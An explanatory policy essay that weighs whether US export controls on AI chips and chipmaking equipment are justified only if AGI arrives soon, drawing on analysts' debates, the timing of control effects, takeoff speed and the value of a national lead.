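# Do AI Export Controls and Race Policies Depend on Short Timelines?

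## The chip controls and the argument from a critical window

In October 2022 the United States stopped its companies from selling China their most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with much of the machinery for making such chips. The government tightened the rules several times up to January 2025 and, under President Trump, has since relaxed some of them. Officials and analysts have defended the controls on several grounds. One is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive within a few years, and the country that reaches it first may gain a lasting advantage. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If it is instead twenty years away, was it a mistake to stop selling Nvidia's best chips to China?

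The International Center for Law & Economics said in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025) that the controls' effectiveness depends on whether "transformative" AI is two or three years away or at least a decade away. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Short timelines put it before about 2030, and long ones after about 2040.

### Chips and the few firms that can make them

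An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications at once, because running an AI model consists mostly of such multiplications. Developers use thousands of these chips together to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) using vast amounts of data. They then use thousands of chips for inference, which means running the finished model for users. "Compute" means the computing power available for both. Because chips differ so much in power, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip.

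Nvidia, an American company, designs its chips and has other companies make them. It dominates the market partly because of its software. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that programmers write for Nvidia's CUDA system, and customers who leave Nvidia must re-solve many hard problems that CUDA already solves for free. Allen cited an estimate that Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, using Stanford's AI Index, attributes 96 percent of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to US firms, including 67 percent to Nvidia.

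Chips are made in fabs, the factories that print circuits onto silicon. The leading operator is TSMC in Taiwan. Lithography, the printing of the pattern with light, limits what a fab can make, and the densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells EUV machines, at more than $100 million each. They are hard to copy because they make the light by striking droplets of tin with a laser, and less than 1 percent of the light's energy reaches the silicon.

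China has none of these machines in production use. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale, of a machine that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was due to receive in 2019. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines with multi-patterning, which splits one fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of each other. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* compares this to making a detailed picture by overlaying stencils. SMIC used this method to make the processor in a 2023 Huawei phone. The chip belonged to what the industry calls the 7-nanometer generation, well past the level at which the American rules were supposed to hold China.

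A fast processor also needs fast memory, because otherwise it sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked close to the processor, and it moves about 3.35 terabytes per second, compared with 25 gigabytes for conventional memory. In 2023, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 53 and 38 percent of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron held the remaining 9 percent.

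### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The first rule was *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. It required a license to sell China any chip that met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second exactly meets the second threshold. BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the license requirement was a ban. The rule also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology.

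Banning chips alone would have left the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, so Allen reads the rule as four restrictions that only make sense together: on chips, on the American software for designing them, on the equipment for making them, and on the components for building that equipment. The equipment controls covered processors of the 16-nanometer generation or better, with corresponding limits for two kinds of memory chip. American citizens and residents needed a license even to help a Chinese fab working above those limits. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking tools, then adopted similar controls, including Dutch limits on the best DUV machines.

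Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its top chips with the data links slowed to 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. The second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), therefore dropped the link-speed test. It kept the 4,800 threshold, renaming the measure total processing performance, and added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. A chip with a score of only 1,600 also fell under the strictest tier if its density reached 5.92, which at that score meant an area of about 270 square millimeters or less. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a few big ones. Somewhat weaker chips went into a second tier, which allowed some sales to China if the seller notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. BIS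 also extended the license requirement to more than forty other countries, because Chinese firms had been buying through foreign subsidiaries.

The December 2024 rules targeted memory and the remaining gaps in the equipment controls. They banned sales to China of HBM2E and later generations of HBM, which Chinese firms had not yet mastered and Huawei's best AI chips still needed. They also extended American jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking tools and added 140 companies to the Entity List, the government's register of restricted buyers.

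The AI Diffusion Rule came last, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would need a license to send advanced chips to any destination, and also to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists three tiers of countries: 18 exempt allies, about 120 countries with a cap on their imports, and a barred group that included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Companies from the top tier could apply for blanket permission to build data centers in most of the world. In return, according to Bloomberg's reporting on the draft, which the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, they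 had to keep at least three quarters of their computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American firms had to keep half of theirs in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

### Scaling laws and the origin of the controls

In the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US government stopped letting Nvidia sell freely to Chinese companies. The historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, gives the best-known explanation. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Miller says the aim shifted from keeping China technologically behind in general to constraining its AI industry, and attributes this to officials who had been following scaling laws. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration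 may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the real cause" of the controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

A scaling law is a regularity that researchers observed in experiments and then extrapolated: larger training runs give more capable models. In its usual mathematical form, the error a model makes in predicting text falls as a power of the compute C that went into its training,

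error ∝ C^(−α),

where α is a small positive number. With α at 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes ten times as much again. If progress works like that, a developer who cannot buy chips in bulk falls behind, however clever its engineers are.

The 2022 thresholds fit Miller's account fairly well. They include a test for link speed, which picks out chips that work in large networks but makes little sense for a chip inside a missile. BIS also left China free to buy powerful processors for single machines such as game consoles. This doesn't prove Miller's account, because supercomputers for nuclear simulation need fast links too. The evidence was stronger by 2023, when BIS wrote that it was revising the thresholds to make sure the controls covered chips for AI training.

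But a scaling law does not imply a date for AGI, so an official could accept all of the above and still expect AGI in 2060. Brookings dates the stronger idea to the period after ChatGPT, when superintelligence (AI well beyond human level) began to look only a few years away, and attributes the 2023 update and the Diffusion Rule to that idea. This is an inference about motives, and officials gave other reasons in the rules themselves. Still, by the end of the Biden administration, people close to the policy were making the argument openly.

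### The argument in four premises

An unnamed government official made it to the *Financial Times*, in words that Farrell reproduces: "We're in a critical window right now, particularly vis-à-vis China." American models were six to 18 months ahead, by the official's estimate, and so "every minute counts". A critical window is a limited period in which a lead in AI decides the long-run balance of power. Spelled out, the argument for the controls runs:

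1. AGI is near.
2. Compute decides who reaches it first.
3. The controls hold China's compute down until then.
4. Whoever arrives first keeps the advantage.

For the first premise, Farrell cites an article by Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. They expected AI "smarter than Nobel Prize winners" in most scientific fields by 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI would probably come during the presidential term then about to begin.

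The second premise is the scaling law applied to a contest between countries. The third is a claim about industrial speed, which Allen stated most plainly. Allen told TIME in January 2025 that a chipmaker needs five to ten years to turn even enormous investments into machines that can make advanced chips, and that China does not have that long if AGI is on the horizon. Premise 3 covers only the period up to the date set in premise 1, so the argument depends on how soon AGI arrives. A ten-year delay would outlast a five-year timeline but cover only half of a twenty-year one.

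Premise 4 depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If AI systems can do AI research, the leader's systems build better systems, which build better ones still. In a fast takeoff, which lasts months, a rival half a year behind may never catch up. A slow takeoff lasts many years and gives the rival time to copy the leader.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas's essay for CSIS, is the fullest statement of the prize. Harithas writes that strategic planners think the first country to reach AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". The chip controls are half of a strategy to get there first. They limit China's compute, while industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad expand America's. Harithas projected that there would be 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a threefold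 gap. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because the American chips are better. A race policy is any policy justified mainly by the need to reach advanced AI before China, and the same four premises can be used to support all such policies.

Yet the essay fits the argument from a critical window poorly. Harithas thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory. He thinks China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and probably the next few sizes up. On this view the controls will constrain China only from around 2030, when a single model may need millions of chips and smuggled, downgraded and homemade ones will no longer suffice. Harithas also calls the timeline of advanced AI uncertain and warns against short-termism. So one can hold premise 4 and support the controls without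 premise 1. The critical window would then open only around 2030, and AGI in 2027 would come too early for the controls to have had their intended effect.

### Reasons that do not need AGI

The government's published case for the controls is different. In the preamble to the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming, and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The 2023 rule explicitly mentioned the most capable AI models, citing their possible use in unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. None of these uses requires AI that can do everything a person can. Some of the concerns predate the current AI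 boom. In 2015, BIS restricted four Chinese organizations over supercomputers it believed were being used for nuclear explosive work.

That earlier attempt also explains why the controls cover a whole country. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers. Allen recounts that the military kept buying them through shell companies, and that one of the centers used the banned chips to build new world-leading machines. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology at the military's disposal, makes it nearly impossible to sell to commercial buyers without also supplying the military. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that the United States should withhold advanced AI from China because China wants it for military modernization. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Jake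 Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calling export controls a way to impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

The window argument depends almost entirely on one event, and it justifies the controls if they are still working when that event happens. The military and surveillance benefits, by contrast, come every year. If a Chinese weapons laboratory has to use slower computers in 2026, the United States gains something that year, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2046. The gain may be modest, and it lasts only as long as China cannot get equivalent chips elsewhere.

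The Trump administration has given another reason for racing that doesn't depend on AGI, though it is hard to reconcile with denying chips to China. According to the website of its *AI Action Plan*, the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. A government that sees the race this way has reason to want American chips in as many foreign data centers as possible, and some of the administration's supporters would include those in China.

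## The argument that controls pay off only if AGI is near

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks China will win in the long run because of American restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". The International Center for Law & Economics quotes the remark in its brief on the controls.

If AGI comes soon, China has no time to replace the chips it cannot buy. Its companies train weaker models, or train good ones but lack the hardware to run many copies of them. If AGI comes late, the same ban helps China build its own chip industry. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their money pays for Chinese fabs and engineers. Eventually China can make AI chips and chipmaking equipment without foreign parts. By then American firms have lost years of revenue, and Washington can no longer pressure China by threatening to withhold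 chips or equipment.

The argument that export controls backfire if AGI arrives late depends on the controls speeding up China's self-supply of chips. Suppose, for illustration, that China would reach self-supply in 2040 if it could buy freely, and in 2035 under the controls. If AGI arrives in 2030, the controls help the United States. If it arrives in 2037, they have backfired, because with free sales China would still depend on Nvidia and Washington could cut off its supply then, though China would keep the chips it had already bought. If AGI arrives in 2045, China makes its own chips either way, and American firms gave up the revenue for nothing. If the controls don't speed China up at all, the 2037 case disappears, and long timelines would make the controls wasteful but not helpful to China.

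### Amodei's two worlds and Thompson's objection

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same or more to get a smarter model. He therefore thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and he expected it in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that several American companies would have the chips, but that whether China would have them depended on the controls.

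Amodei described two possible worlds. If China gets millions of chips, both countries have powerful AI, and he thought China might then pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China doesn't get them, only the United States and its allies have such systems, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become a durable one, but that it was unclear whether it would.

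Amodei was not very worried about smuggling, because he thought $1 billion of trade could be hidden but $100 billion could not. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and some were probably smuggled.

Amodei also guesses in the essay that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute, using the same methods, would reach each level log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years later. At the slower rate that Amodei's team estimated in 2020, 1.68-fold a year, the delay would be almost four and a half years. This estimate is crude because it holds both sides' compute fixed, but it suggests that even very successful controls would delay a rival by only a few years. Amodei says little about what happens if AGI takes longer than expected. He thinks China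 can't replace American chips with its own because Chinese chips won't be competitive "any time soon", which is much less reassuring if AGI arrives in 2040 than if it arrives in 2027.

The International Center for Law & Economics presents Amodei's dispute with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, as one about timelines. In January 2025, Thompson warned that denying China chips would lead to competition in an industry that the United States dominates. A month later, Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* proposed ending the chip ban. Under its proposal, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and Huawei could have its own designs made at TSMC, but the equipment controls would become much stricter.

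The essay's main reason for this is Taiwan, and it does not depend on any view about AGI. As long as China needs TSMC's chips, it has a strong incentive to leave the island alone. The controls have weakened that incentive while the American AI industry has come to depend completely on TSMC. Selling China good chips while denying it the machines to make its own would restore its dependence. Thompson's worry is greater if AGI is near, because a China that expects to fall behind in military AI and cannot buy the chips to catch up has a reason to move against Taiwan sooner. Different timelines therefore do not fully explain why the two men disagree about the chip ban. In a follow-up, Thompson granted that ending the ban "might be a mistake" and hoped that people who wanted more controls would admit the same about their own view.

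Others have used the conditional argument more directly. In 2026, Brookings defended looser chip controls on the ground that superintelligence was not imminent. A year earlier, Henry Farrell had applied the argument to the AI Diffusion Rule, which Farrell said rested on five bets: that more compute keeps producing more powerful AI, that AGI is close, that export controls can stop chips, that BIS has the staff and data to run such a scheme, and that the Trump administration would want it, which it did not. Farrell wrote that if "AGI by 2027" proved wrong, an American lead would matter less and fade sooner, because the AI would be less useful and could not improve itself.

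Farrell also saw that the bets are connected. If AGI is close, the United States doesn't have to get everything right, as long as it stays ahead for long enough. An understaffed agency with imperfect rules might keep most chips away from determined smugglers for two years, but over twenty years every weakness in enforcement has time to grow. Farrell was very confident that AGI was not close, but acknowledged that this prediction could be wrong.

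### Too late or beside the point

David Manheim, a policy researcher, made the stronger claim in 2025 that chip policy comes too late if timelines are short and matters little if they are long. Fabs and power plants take years to build, so a government that starts now cannot change much before 2028. If AGI arrives by then, the location of the chips is already settled.

If AI instead develops gradually and adds between one and five percentage points to yearly economic growth by 2030, Manheim expects it to spread everywhere long before the extra growth gives any country a decisive advantage. Chips, like other capital, go where they earn the most. A ban works like a heavy tax, which raises the price and makes smuggling profitable but doesn't stop the trade. Growth then depends on who uses AI. If Chinese factories are allowed to use American AI agents and American factories aren't, China gets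 the growth, whoever owns the data center. Manheim advises focusing on adoption and cheap electricity instead of a ban.

This argument confuses subsidizing domestic chip factories with restricting chip exports. Factories are slow to build, so a subsidy granted in 2025 comes too late for AGI in 2027, but a refusal to sell chips takes effect with the next shipment. Both of Manheim's main critics raised this difference in some form.

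Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, treated timelines as a spectrum rather than a choice between short and long. He agreed that China could largely catch up in chipmaking if AGI came after 2035, but thought this much less likely before then. The controls would matter most if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2035, and they might leave the United States with some advantage even later. A lead of two or three years in compute could also be decisive without a sudden explosion of AI progress. Better AI helps engineers design better chips, write more efficient software and cool data centers more cheaply, all of which produce more compute.

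Wildeford's other main point was that a country with more compute can run more AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. If American and Chinese models are equally good and the United States has ten times the compute, it can run ten times as many agents. If each agent can do the work of an employee, that is ten times the workforce. This holds whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2034, as long as the ratio lasts. This is also a reply to the point about adoption, because a country with few chips cannot adopt AI very widely unless it rents someone else's.

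A tenfold American lead in computing power looks more like what strict controls might achieve than what the existing ones had achieved when Wildeford wrote. CSIS projected a threefold gap for the end of 2025, though that figure counts chips and so understates the lead in computing power.

Manheim argued that sanctions only shift prices, citing Russian oil, which India and China kept buying. Wildeford replied that shifting the price was worth a lot. Russian oil sold for $15 to $20 a barrel below Brent, the international benchmark, throughout 2024 and 2025, and Russia also had to pay for a shadow fleet and longer routes. Chips should be easier to control than oil, because so few companies can make them.

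### Which control suits which date

Erich Grunewald, who has studied Chinese chipmaking, asked how long each kind of control takes to affect AI systems. A company that can buy chips needs six to 12 months to get and install them, then six to 18 months to develop a model with them. The total is one to two and a half years, which Grunewald rounds to one or two. Controls affect the running of existing models sooner.

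Equipment controls take longer to have an effect, because a fab keeps working with the machines it already has. Grunewald cites the 2019 EUV ban, which he thinks was clearly holding SMIC back by 2023. New equipment controls from 2025 would begin to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect AI systems one or two years later. The delays for controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably fall in between. The last column below follows from these delays.

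| Control | What causes the delay | First effect on Chinese AI of a rule set in 2025 | Arrival of AGI that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Buying and installing chips, then training a model | About 2027, and sooner for running existing models | From about 2027 until China can replace the chips |
| High-bandwidth memory and design software | Designing and making the chips comes first | Between 2027 and 2030 | From the late 2020s |
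| Chipmaking equipment | Fabs go on using the machines they have, so output suffers only after some years | Around 2030 | The 2030s, until China builds its own machines |

Equipment controls fit medium timelines better than short ones, although people often defend them by saying that AGI is two years away. New equipment controls would be nearly useless if AGI arrived in 2028, because they wouldn't have much effect until later. But they may be the most valuable controls of all if AGI arrives in 2034, because they also prolong the effect of the chip controls by leaving Chinese fabs with worse machines, which make fewer substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

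Older controls could matter even if AGI is near. The EUV example implies that equipment controls take four years to hurt chip production and another one or two to affect AI models. On that schedule, the equipment controls of October 2022 would affect models in 2027 or 2028, so an official who believed in 2022 that AGI was five years away could reasonably have wanted them. The delays also apply when a government loosens the rules. Chips that Nvidia sells to China in 2026 would show up in Chinese models in about 2027 or 2028, when people with short timelines would least want them to.

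By the same table, Thompson's combination of unrestricted chip sales and strict equipment controls makes sense if AGI is a decade or more away. China would get compute now, when it would matter less, and would find it harder to make its own chips later. If AGI arrives in 2028, this combination would be close to the worst for the United States in the race itself.

Manheim accepted a good deal of this. He agreed that timelines form a spectrum, and that policies made in 2025 on chips could affect Chinese models from about 2027, and those on equipment from about 2030. He also gave up his assumption that Chinese developers could simply rent compute abroad, so that it hardly mattered who owned the chips. Grunewald pointed out that leading developers mostly want their own data centers or exclusive deals with a partner, and that Chinese privacy law makes foreign computing services harder to use.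 The United States could also deny China most of the world's rentable compute. Manheim then wrote that these points should materially change his conclusions, and that export controls on chips probably would matter.

Manheim still thought that policies to move chip *production* would come too late or matter too little. He said that equipment controls that start to take effect in 2030 were irrelevant to people who expect the decisive events by 2029 or 2030, which is correct for people with those timelines. He also still thought that Chinese investment would swamp Western production if takeoff came after 2035. Grunewald doubted this, and thought that controls could affect China's access to compute well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. For the very shortest timelines, Manheim thought the urgent task was international cooperation to keep AI under human control, which a fight over hardware makes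 harder. He called the question "very much unclear" and asked for explicit models of how each policy was supposed to work on each timeline.

### The window of 2028

The window argument has continued past its original date. In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a paper with two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects "transformative AI systems to have arrived". According to *2028* (2026), the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon, but the opportunity may not last long.

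In the first scenario, the US government acts, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling away. When American companies make a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the government doesn't act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China spreads them quickly through its economy and armed forces. The paper recommends that the government stop smuggling, close off the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent banned chips, and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants restricted, so it has a commercial interest in these policies as well as a view about security.

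Its account of the prize has changed since January 2025. The paper describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. Model quality matters most in this contest, but adoption at home and sales abroad matter too. An advantage doesn't have to decide everything in a single year. The urgency comes from the claim that a lead grows, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods.

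Anthropic also answers the objection about self-supply by pointing out that China launched its big chip programs, including Made in China 2025 and its national semiconductor fund, years before the controls and has still not caught up. In one forecast the paper cites, Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In another, the American advantage is about eleven to one if Washington tightens its rules further.

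The dates of the programs show only that the Chinese government wanted its own chips before 2022. A chip industry also needs customers, and Chinese AI companies had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips until the controls limited their access to Nvidia's. Anthropic quotes a Chinese executive who dismissed the idea that American imports would slow China's effort to supply its own chips, but he wants to buy American chips and so has a motive to say this. The Huawei figures are better evidence, because they suggest that any push from the controls has not produced much yet. However, they run only to 2027, and the objection is about the 2030s.

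The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticized the timeline itself. In 2025 Amodei had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, but the company's later paper was about 2028. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AGI to the basketball player Bruno Caboclo, whom a commentator once called "two years away from being two years away". The comparison is a little unfair, since systems that "have arrived" by 2028 may have arrived in 2027, so the forecast has moved by a year at most and possibly not at all. Ding's practical point is stronger. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the benefits of controls matter less, and the risk that they speed up China's own chip industry matters more.

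Another problem with a predicted AGI date that keeps moving back is that the government can justify the controls again every year, because the window is always the next two years, while China uses each of those years to replace what it cannot buy.

Some of the measures Anthropic proposes suit its 2028 date better than others. Action against smuggling, rented compute and distillation could make a difference by then. New equipment controls introduced in 2026 would not affect AI systems until about 2031, if Grunewald is right about the delays. A ban on servicing the machines China already has might work faster, since machines break down, but most of the benefit would still come after Anthropic's scenarios end. The equipment measures would therefore matter mainly if the 2028 date is too early.

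### What the argument needs

Most steps in the argument do not depend on AGI arriving soon. Denying China chips reduces its compute in any year, which means weaker models or fewer copies of them. Wildeford's tenfold workforce would be as useful in 2034 as in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* defends the controls on roughly this basis. It says that the American edge in AI rests on computing power alone, and that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work. This defense requires China to stay behind, but it does not require AGI.

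Short timelines matter to the case for controls in two other ways. They make it easier to accept costs and leaks that would be hard to tolerate for twenty years, as Farrell noticed. They also make it likely that AGI arrives before China can supply itself with chips. The window argument depends on that order of events, so the year AGI arrives settles little unless it is compared with the year China catches up. Wildeford and Manheim both treat 2035 as roughly when China becomes able to close the gap, although Wildeford is less sure that it will. Grunewald thinks the controls could still limit China in the 2040s. Someone who expects AGI in 2038 should therefore doubt the window argument if Manheim is right about Chinese chipmaking, but can still accept it if Grunewald is right.

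## How the speed of takeoff changes what a lead is worth

People who expect AGI soon often expect a fast takeoff too, but these are separate forecasts. AGI could arrive in 2028 and then improve slowly because researchers are short of chips for experiments, or it could arrive in 2045 and go far beyond human ability within a year. The arrival date affects whether export controls are still working when AGI comes, and the speed of takeoff affects how much a lead is worth then.

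| | Fast takeoff (months) | Slow takeoff (many years) |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI by about 2030** | A lead of a few months can become a gap of several years' progress, while China still lacks chips. | The follower reaches each level a few months late. The leader gets earlier profits and military uses, and more compute lets it run more AI systems. |
| **AGI after about 2040** | A lead is worth as much as in the cell above, but the country that leads in 2026 may have lost it by then. Factories and power plants may matter more than chips bought today. | A lead brings modest, temporary benefits. China has probably had time to build its own chip industry, and adoption matters more than a few months' difference between models. |

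The argument from a critical window assumes the top left cell.

### A nine-month lead at two speeds

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, put China eight months behind the American frontier in the Council's June 2026 conversation *The AI Trilemma*. Suppose the gap is nine months on the day the leader builds AI that can do AI research. If progress continues at its old pace, the follower builds such AI nine months later, but the leader has made nine more months of progress by then, so the gap is unchanged.

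Now suppose the new AI speeds up the leader's research fivefold. In the nine months the follower takes to reach the starting point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 9 × 5 = 45 months at the old pace. The follower then gets the same speed-up and makes that progress in nine months. It is still nine months behind, but the gap in capability is five times as large as it would be without the speed-up.

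So a fast takeoff doesn't by itself make a lead permanent. If the leader's AI reaches a limit and stops improving, the follower's AI reaches the same limit nine months later. The lead lasts only if the leader uses those months to do something irreversible, or if the follower can't improve as quickly as the leader did, for instance because it has fewer chips.

Copying the leader's model shrinks the gap. Suppose the leader is progressing at five times the old pace when spies steal its model six months into the takeoff. The leader has by then made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, and the follower gets nearly all of it at once. But the two countries still have different numbers of chips to run the model on. If the follower can only speed up threefold, the gap grows again by two months of progress every month and reaches 24 months after a year. Chip controls could therefore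 still matter after a successful theft.

Distillation helps a follower less in a fast takeoff, because the follower can only distill models whose answers it can collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies keep models more powerful than their public ones. If progress is five times faster and the public model is six months older than the best internal one, even perfect distillation leaves the follower behind by what would have been 30 months of progress at the old pace. A company loses this protection if it sells access to its newest model immediately.

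### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every other country. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in "The free world must prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, which he compares to that from nuclear weapons. He also thinks every month of lead matters for safety, because he considers a tight race the most dangerous situation.

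In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, written for the AI research group Forethought, Tom Davidson considers how a country could pull ahead peacefully through economic growth. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one keeps the same relative advantage. After AGI, however, growth may become superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. An early leader's relative advantage would then keep growing.

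If every country follows the same growth path and the leader is nine months ahead, the leader's gain relative to the others is the amount an economy grows in nine months. At 3 percent annual growth, that is about 2 percent. If economies double every year, it is 68 percent, and a leader that started with a quarter of world output would have 36 percent. If they grow tenfold every year, the leader's output relative to the others rises 5.6-fold, and its share of world output would be about 65 percent. So a nine-month lead gives one country most of the world economy only at growth rates that would require robots to build factories, and more robots, extremely quickly.

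The lag also has to last. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant thought stopping technology from spreading would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that people leak and spy at ordinary human speed, however fast the leader's AI is working. In the fivefold example, an idea that takes six months to leak is 30 months out of date when it arrives. This argument works well for ideas that spread through gossip and job changes, but less well for the theft of a whole model, which transfers years of progress at once.

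Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. That is a major assumption when one of them is China, which has nuclear weapons. A country with two thirds of world output could still lose its cities in a nuclear war. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to destroy nearly all its missiles and submarines, or stop whatever it launched, and be confident enough in its own weapons and defenses to stake millions of lives on them. Superintelligent AI might design these systems, but the leader would still have to build and test them before the rival caught up. A rival that saw this coming could also threaten war while its arsenal still worked.

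Mallaby even thinks a somewhat stronger China could be stabilizing, since the only country to use atomic bombs, the United States, did so while it had a monopoly on them. That is thin evidence, because the United States kept its monopoly for four more years without using the bomb again. Mallaby also objects that armies, governments and companies argue about liability, data and supervision before they adopt anything, so having the best model in a laboratory does not win the race. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) likewise includes a possible outcome of AGI in which bottlenecks are severe, competitors soon catch up and governments cope easily.

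These frictions would slow the use of AI more than they would slow the takeoff itself. An AI company needs nobody else's permission to use its own models for research, so its software could improve very fast while hospitals and ministries were still considering last year's version. But the leader needs weapons or factories as well as software to gain a decisive advantage.

### Experiments, chips and factories

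Research has bottlenecks of its own. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers must become for AI progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better methods in turn require both research labor and compute for experiments, which Cotra treats as equally important:

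pace of new methods ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, the required increase in labor is the square of the speedup, so labor must rise four to nine times for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough final estimate is that labor must rise tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

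By the same arithmetic, the fivefold pace in the nine-month example would require methods to improve seven to nine times as fast and labor to increase about 50- to 80-fold, before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find.

AI might supply that much labor, because each improvement gives a company more and better AI researchers. Progress accelerates if these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from past data that they could. In a back-of-the-envelope model from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the AI workforce grows from 30,000 researchers at the level of top human experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. The specific numbers are very uncertain, as the essay acknowledges.

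In Cotra's formula, human researchers with a tenth of a rival's experiment compute still improve their methods about a third as fast. But once AI does nearly all the research, labor also depends on chips, so a country with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of both the labor and the experiment compute, and moves a tenth as fast. If this is even roughly right, automating research makes a lead in compute more valuable, which is probably the best reason to think that chip controls matter most in a fast takeoff.

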